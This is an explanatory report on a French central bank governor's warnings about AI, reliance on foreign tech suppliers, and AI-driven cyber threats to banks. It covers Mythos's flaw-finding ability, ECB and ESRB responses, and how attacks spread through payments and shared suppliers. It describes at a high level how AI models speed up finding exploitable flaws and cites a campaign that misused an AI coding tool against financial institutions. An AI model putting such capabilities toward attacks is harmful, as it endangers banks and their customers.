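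Other European officials share the concern. In a June 2026 warning to banks, Frank Elderson of the ECB's Executive Board discussed Europe's reliance on outside suppliers of technology, energy and financial services, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank warns banks to strengthen resilience*. The European Supervisory Authorities also asked for vigilance in the EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies*.

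A European supplier would help most against foreign political pressure. The US government could order an American company to hand over data or cut off a customer, and a French court might be unable to stop it. A company with its owners, staff and computers in Europe would be harder for a foreign government to coerce. But if it ran an American model on American chips, it would still depend heavily on American suppliers.

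Whether a supplier is European or American makes little difference to the risk from outages. The authorities judged SAP and Deutsche Telekom critical even though both are European. If every French bank moved from one American cloud to one European cloud, control would pass to a European company, but the market would be just as concentrated.

There is also a good case for using large foreign suppliers. They spread the cost of security staff, spare data centres and research over millions of customers, so they may offer a safer and cheaper service than a bank or a smaller rival could. A bank that chose a weaker AI model to support European industry might catch less fraud.

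In an invented example, ten banks run their own computers, and each bank's system fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. All ten then move to one large cloud that fails on only 0.1% of days. The move is sensible for each bank because it now has a tenth as many failures. But all ten fail together about once every three years, which would practically never have happened before. No single bank bears the harm of that shared risk, so none has much reason to avoid it.

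If five of the banks moved to an equally reliable European cloud, and the two clouds failed independently, both would be down on the same day only about once in 2,700 years. But one half of the banks or the other would lose service about every sixteen months. That is probably better for the financial system, since the banks still running could carry on with payments. It depends on the European cloud being just as reliable, and on the two clouds not sharing a model or software that fails in both.

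The case for European suppliers is therefore much stronger if they add to the choice of suppliers than if they replace American ones. Villeroy de Galhau did not make that distinction, which would be a reason to help banks keep a working second supplier, wherever it is based, rather than to favour European companies in general.

Building a European alternative would also take money that Europe has struggled to raise. In October, Villeroy de Galhau listed digital technology and AI among the sectors that European savings should finance, through measures such as pension funds and public-private venture capital. He said fundraising by French fintechs had risen by more than 20% in the first half of 2025, but mainly through a few large deals, often with investors from outside Europe. In June, he had said that EU venture capital funds raised a fifth as much as those in the United States between 2013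 and 2023. His remedies might help over a decade, but they would do little for a bank that must renew its cloud contract next year.

### Regulation, innovation and simpler rules

Villeroy de Galhau believed Europe could oversee technology more strictly without holding back its companies. In June 2025 he argued that well-designed regulation lets innovation and stability advance together, because innovation needs trust to last and stability without innovation is stasis. He cited Europe's early regulation of crypto-assets, which he said supported the secure development of digital finance.

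The evidence on whether regulation produces more innovation in AI is mixed. A bank may be more willing to buy a credit model if it knows what the supervisor will check. But the AI Act set duties before the standards explaining how to meet them were ready, so firms had to prepare without knowing exactly how they would be tested. This is consistent with Villeroy de Galhau's claim only because he limited it to well-designed rules. In October he pointed out that the ACPR answers 98% of fintechs' first enquiries within two weeks. This suggests that the supervisor is accessible, but it does not show that regulation produces more innovation.

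He also wanted fewer rules for banks. In May 2026 he said that complex rules and overlapping procedures were making European finance less competitive, and called for simplification "without deregulating like the Americans". He thought requirements should be proportionate to risk, but that their overall level need not fall. ACPR's *Rapport Annuel 2025* (2026) takes the same position. His promise to add little to the AI Act's burden is part of this push for simpler rules.

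Proportionate supervision may, however, mean more supervision of suppliers. In the same May speech, he said that financial firms could no longer regard some of their suppliers as mere service providers. According to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), the ECB asked major banks in July 2026 for plans that included closer scrutiny of technology suppliers, and postponed an annual questionnaire on technology risk to give them time.

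In September the European Banking Authority replaced its 2019 guidelines on outsourcing with guidelines on a wider range of suppliers outside information technology, as Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) explains. The authority hoped to make the rules more consistent, but banks will have more supplier relationships to examine. Postponing a questionnaire is an easy way to save them work, but cutting the register of suppliers would be a poor way to do so, because the authorities use it to identify the companies that banks cannot do without.

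## The May 2026 speech on AI and cyberattacks

Villeroy de Galhau gave his third warning on 21 May 2026, when he presented the ACPR's annual report for the eleventh and last time, less than two weeks before he left office. He listed four developments since 2015 that supervisors had not always foreseen: Brexit, climate change, the digital revolution and the return of geopolitics. Discussing the digital revolution, he said that cybersecurity, once a subject for experts, was now "a genuine systemic risk".

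He then pointed to a "quantum leap" in the performance of some generative AI models, naming Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's 5.5 model. He said AI had "turbocharged" the threat, and he asked banks and supervisors for "responsiveness and responsibility".

Villeroy de Galhau was more definite than in 2025, when he said only that AI could amplify herding or worsen dependence. But he spent only three sentences on AI's effect on cyberattacks, gave no figures and proposed no new measures. He also did not explain what responsibility would require of a bank.

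### What Mythos changed

Most large programs contain flaws that nobody has found. Finding a serious one used to take highly skilled people a long time, which held back both attackers and defenders. Mythos, an AI model Anthropic unveiled in early April 2026, can do much of that work quickly. Campus Cyber (2026), a French cybersecurity centre, judged the improvement probably real, subject to an independent European check. It cited tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and security fixes to widely used software, such as the Firefox browser, for flaws found with the help of AI.

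One of the institute's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average. A few months later, the newest models could finish it on the same budget, according to the European Systemic Risk Board's (ESRB) *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Anthropic had not trained Mythos mainly to find flaws. The ESRB notes that developers trained these models to write good code, and it expects other models to match them soon.

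A perfect score does not show that a model could break into a well-defended bank. Such tests mostly use simulated systems with minimal security, Banque de France staff caution in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in June after the governor had left.

The main change for banks is that they have less time to react. The ESRB warns that the gap between the discovery of a flaw and its widespread use in attacks could shrink from weeks to hours. Suppose a bank takes ten days to test and install a repair. If attackers need three weeks to learn how to use the flaw, the bank fixes it in time, but if they need one day, the bank is exposed for nine days. Twenty such flaws a year could leave it exposed for up to 180 days.

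If the bank skips its tests to install every repair immediately, a bad repair can do as much damage as an attack. Beau (2026) recalled in *Cybersécurité*, a September speech, that a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike put 8.5 million computers out of action in July 2024. Acting quickly can therefore conflict with acting responsibly. Financial rules add to the difficulty by requiring banks to test changes before making them.

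### How an attack on one firm becomes systemic

The 2025 annual report of the High Council for Financial Stability has a chapter on how cyberattacks spread. Staff at the Treasury and the Banque de France prepared the report, so the wording is not Villeroy de Galhau's. However, he and the council's other members adopted it on 3 March 2026, and his vote associates him with it more closely than with the 2024 chapter on AI.

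Payments are the most direct way for a cyberattack on one bank to affect others. When a large bank cannot send money, other banks do not receive funds they expected and may hold back their own payments. The High Council cites a study of the US payment system by Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, who simulated an attack on one of its five largest participants. On average, the attack impaired 38% of the rest of the network, measured by bank assets. If the other banks hoarded cash in response, between 5% and 35% of the day's payments by value would not go through.

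A smaller case in November 2023 shows how this can start. Criminals attacked ICBC Financial Services, the American subsidiary of a Chinese state bank, with ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays. The firm could not settle large batches of clients' trades in US government bonds. Its parent bank had to inject capital urgently, and employees passed settlement details to the other firms on USB sticks. About $37 billion of transactions remained pending. The firm was only mid-sized, and some of its servers were too old to run the malicious software. The attack made government bonds harder to trade for a time but did not cause a crisis.

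Shared suppliers can spread the damage further. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, customers of the companies hit lost an estimated $7.3 billion in profits, four times the losses that the direct victims reported. The governor was already worried about shared suppliers in October 2025. An attacker who gets into a supplier that thirty banks use may not need to break into the banks themselves.

Lost or altered data are harder to deal with than an outage. If attackers changed the records of both the central depository and a bank that holds securities for investors, neither could use the other's records to check who owned what. Managers would have to choose between reopening quickly and making sure the records were right. A long closure would frighten customers, but reopening with wrong balances could spread the errors to other firms.

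Customers who cannot see their money may also lose confidence in banks that nobody has attacked. The High Council cites Duffie and Younger, who found that twelve large American institutions had enough liquid assets to survive a fairly large run of this kind, but warned that payments might still move too slowly to protect the wider economy. Every main French bank stayed above its capital requirements in the European stress test, but a bank with plenty of capital still cannot pay anyone if its systems are locked.

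The High Council also cites research that attackers target finance more often than other industries, but that its average losses are lower because it spends more on security. In 2018 the Bank of England thought that only states could cause a shock large enough to threaten the financial system. The High Council considers that view out of date and points to Costa Rica, where a criminal group's attack in 2022 led the president to declare a national emergency. However, that attack crippled government agencies, so it is weaker evidence of what criminals could do to a banking system.

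A month before Anthropic unveiled Mythos, the High Council described AI mainly as an amplifier of existing risks. The Banque de France still took much the same view in June, calling the new models a "structural shift" that makes attacks faster, larger and easier to mount without changing the basic nature of the risk.

### Fraud, false news and bank runs

Criminals who can persuade someone to send them money do not need a software flaw. Generative AI can write fluent messages tailored to each victim, and other tools can imitate a person's voice from a recording. An accountant may well make an urgent transfer if the person requesting it sounds like the chief executive. In 2024 fraudsters promoted a bogus investment with a deepfake (a convincing fake video) of Mugur Isărescu, the governor of Romania's central bank.

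Frauds like these can ruin a household or a small company, but they rarely threaten the financial system, because the victim or the bank bears the loss and other payments continue. Simple precautions also help, such as calling the chief executive back on a known number, which works however convincing the imitation is.

False news is more dangerous to stability because it can reach all of a bank's customers at once. In May 2023, fake pictures of a fire at the Pentagon set off a few minutes of rapid selling in American markets. In June 2024, attackers who said they had stolen data from Sicoob, a Brazilian financial cooperative, called it the most dangerous bank in Brazil and urged customers to withdraw their deposits. The High Council describes both cases, though it does not say AI was involved in the second.

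A rumour is also more believable during a real outage, when customers cannot check their balances. The ESRB has warned that misinformation could make a cyberattack worse, according to Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026). Savers lose little by withdrawing money over a false rumour, but may lose access to it for days if they ignore a true one. Deposit insurance in the EU covers up to €100,000 per customer at each bank, which gives most households a reason to stay calm, but many companies have far more than that in their accounts.

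Villeroy de Galhau did not mention fraud in the May speech, although as governor he chaired France's payment security observatory. The arguments about deepfakes and false news come from the High Council's chapter and, earlier, from Brousse and colleagues.

### Tests, incident reports and the ECB's instructions

Villeroy de Galhau said the ACPR had prepared through the DORA regulation and its own new directorate for innovation, data and technological risk. DORA requires every financial firm it covers to run a yearly programme of resilience tests. The most important firms must also undergo an exercise about every three years in which specialists imitate the methods of real attackers. A joint team from the ACPR, the Banque de France and the AMF oversees these exercises in France.

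Three years is a long time between tests when AI models went from completing a third of the British simulation to completing all of it within months. A bank that passed in 2025 may not be able to withstand attackers who use newer models.

When firms report a major incident under DORA, they must also estimate its cost. Those estimates should help researchers, who have had so little reliable data that their figures for the worldwide cost of cyberattacks differ enormously. But because firms report incidents only after the damage has begun, other banks can learn from the reports about a supplier that attackers have already breached, but not about a flaw that nobody has used yet.

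The week after the speech, the ECB called in the banks it supervises, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026). It told them to fix their systems faster, Pape's *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (2026) reported on 29 May. In June the ACPR wrote to the French trade associations. Beau said it had asked firms to expose fewer systems to the internet, secure access to them, improve detection and install fixes more quickly.

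On 7 July, Claudia Buch, the ECB's head of banking supervision, gave the chief executives of about 110 banks until 31 October to submit a plan against AI-related cyber threats, Colliander (2026) reported in *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit*. The order also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, according to Pape (2026) in *ECB tells banks*. The ESRB published a warning the same day in which it asked the operators of payment and settlement systems to review their defences, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

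The authorities have also rehearsed a crisis together. The Banque de France's *Le groupe d'experts cybersécurité du G7 conduit avec succès son exercice* (2026) describes how finance ministries, central banks and supervisors took part in a simulated attack on all the G7 countries at once. Such exercises help officials share information and agree on what to tell the public, which matters most if false news is spreading.

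The ECB's 2026 review found cyber or technology weaknesses at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). These figures cover weaknesses of every size and do not count successful attacks, but they suggest that many banks would struggle to repair their systems in hours.

### European access to Mythos

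A bank with access to Mythos could search its own software for flaws before an attacker did. Anthropic chose who could use the model, giving access through Project Glasswing to technology companies, banks and governments, at first mostly American. The EU was still negotiating for access on 22 May, the day after the governor's speech, according to ActuIA. DORA did not help, because it requires banks to manage their risks but does not require AI companies to supply them with tools.

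Anthropic later gave some institutions in the EU access, though not in every member state. It then withdrew access to its latest models, citing US export controls, according to the ESRB's July note. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, obtained access in September. The agency was testing Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ENISA's access lets European officials judge for themselves what the models can do, but a French bank still needs its own access to scan its payment software.

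Using the model also creates risks. Beau expects such models to become indispensable for security, but said banks often have to give them very wide access to their computer systems. An attacker who took over a model could reach much of the bank, and sensitive information could pass to a few suppliers outside Europe. The export controls are an example of the political risk behind the governor's call for European AI.

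### Attacks so far and AI as a defence

The Banque de France counted an average of four malicious incidents a month in March and April 2026, up from three in January and February. It found no sign that the war in Iran or other geopolitical tensions had caused the increase. Two extra incidents in two months are too few to show a trend, and Mythos had existed for only a few weeks of that period.

In 2025, French firms reported about 40 major incidents that the authorities attributed to cybercriminals, a fifth of all major technology and payment incidents. In 53% of the malicious incidents, the attackers had compromised a service provider. None of the reports mentioned AI, but this is weak evidence that attackers were not using it, because a bank can often see what an intruder took but not which tools the intruder ran on their own computers.

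The Banque de France cites a spying campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 and linked to China. The attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against various organisations, including financial institutions, and automated almost all of the campaign. This supports Villeroy de Galhau's claim that AI was speeding up attacks, and the tool was much weaker than Mythos. However, nobody had publicly reported an attack with Mythos on a European institution before the summer of 2026, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*.

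By November, malicious acts still made up a relatively small share of major incidents at euro-area banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). About one in five cyber incidents had started with an outside provider. The French figure is much higher, but it covers only major malicious incidents.

The argument that AI will help defenders is that they can use it first. A software company can run a model on its product before selling it and remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have found years later. Campus Cyber reports that some American security companies already do this. Beau adds that models can also write fixes. If developers fixed most of the serious flaws in widely used programs, even an attacker with an excellent model would find little to exploit.

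The ESRB accepts that defences will probably improve in the long run but says attackers have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and loses little by failing, while a bank has to keep its payments running during repairs and must often wait for a supplier to write the fixes. The bank may also depend on decades-old systems, or on free software whose volunteers cannot keep up with the number of flaws reported to them using AI.

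Wendelborn's ECB study *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026) also concluded that AI could favour attackers, because it makes attacks cheaper and protection more expensive. The study identified a risk even for banks with strong security, since not all of them have access to the best models, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). The same month, ECB president Christine Lagarde called AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

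Small banks are likely to find the transition hardest. Security software, specialist staff and dealings with regulators cost a small bank nearly as much as a large one, so they take up a larger share of its budget. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry schemes so that firms can use advanced models together, much as the governor had proposed for audits of suppliers.
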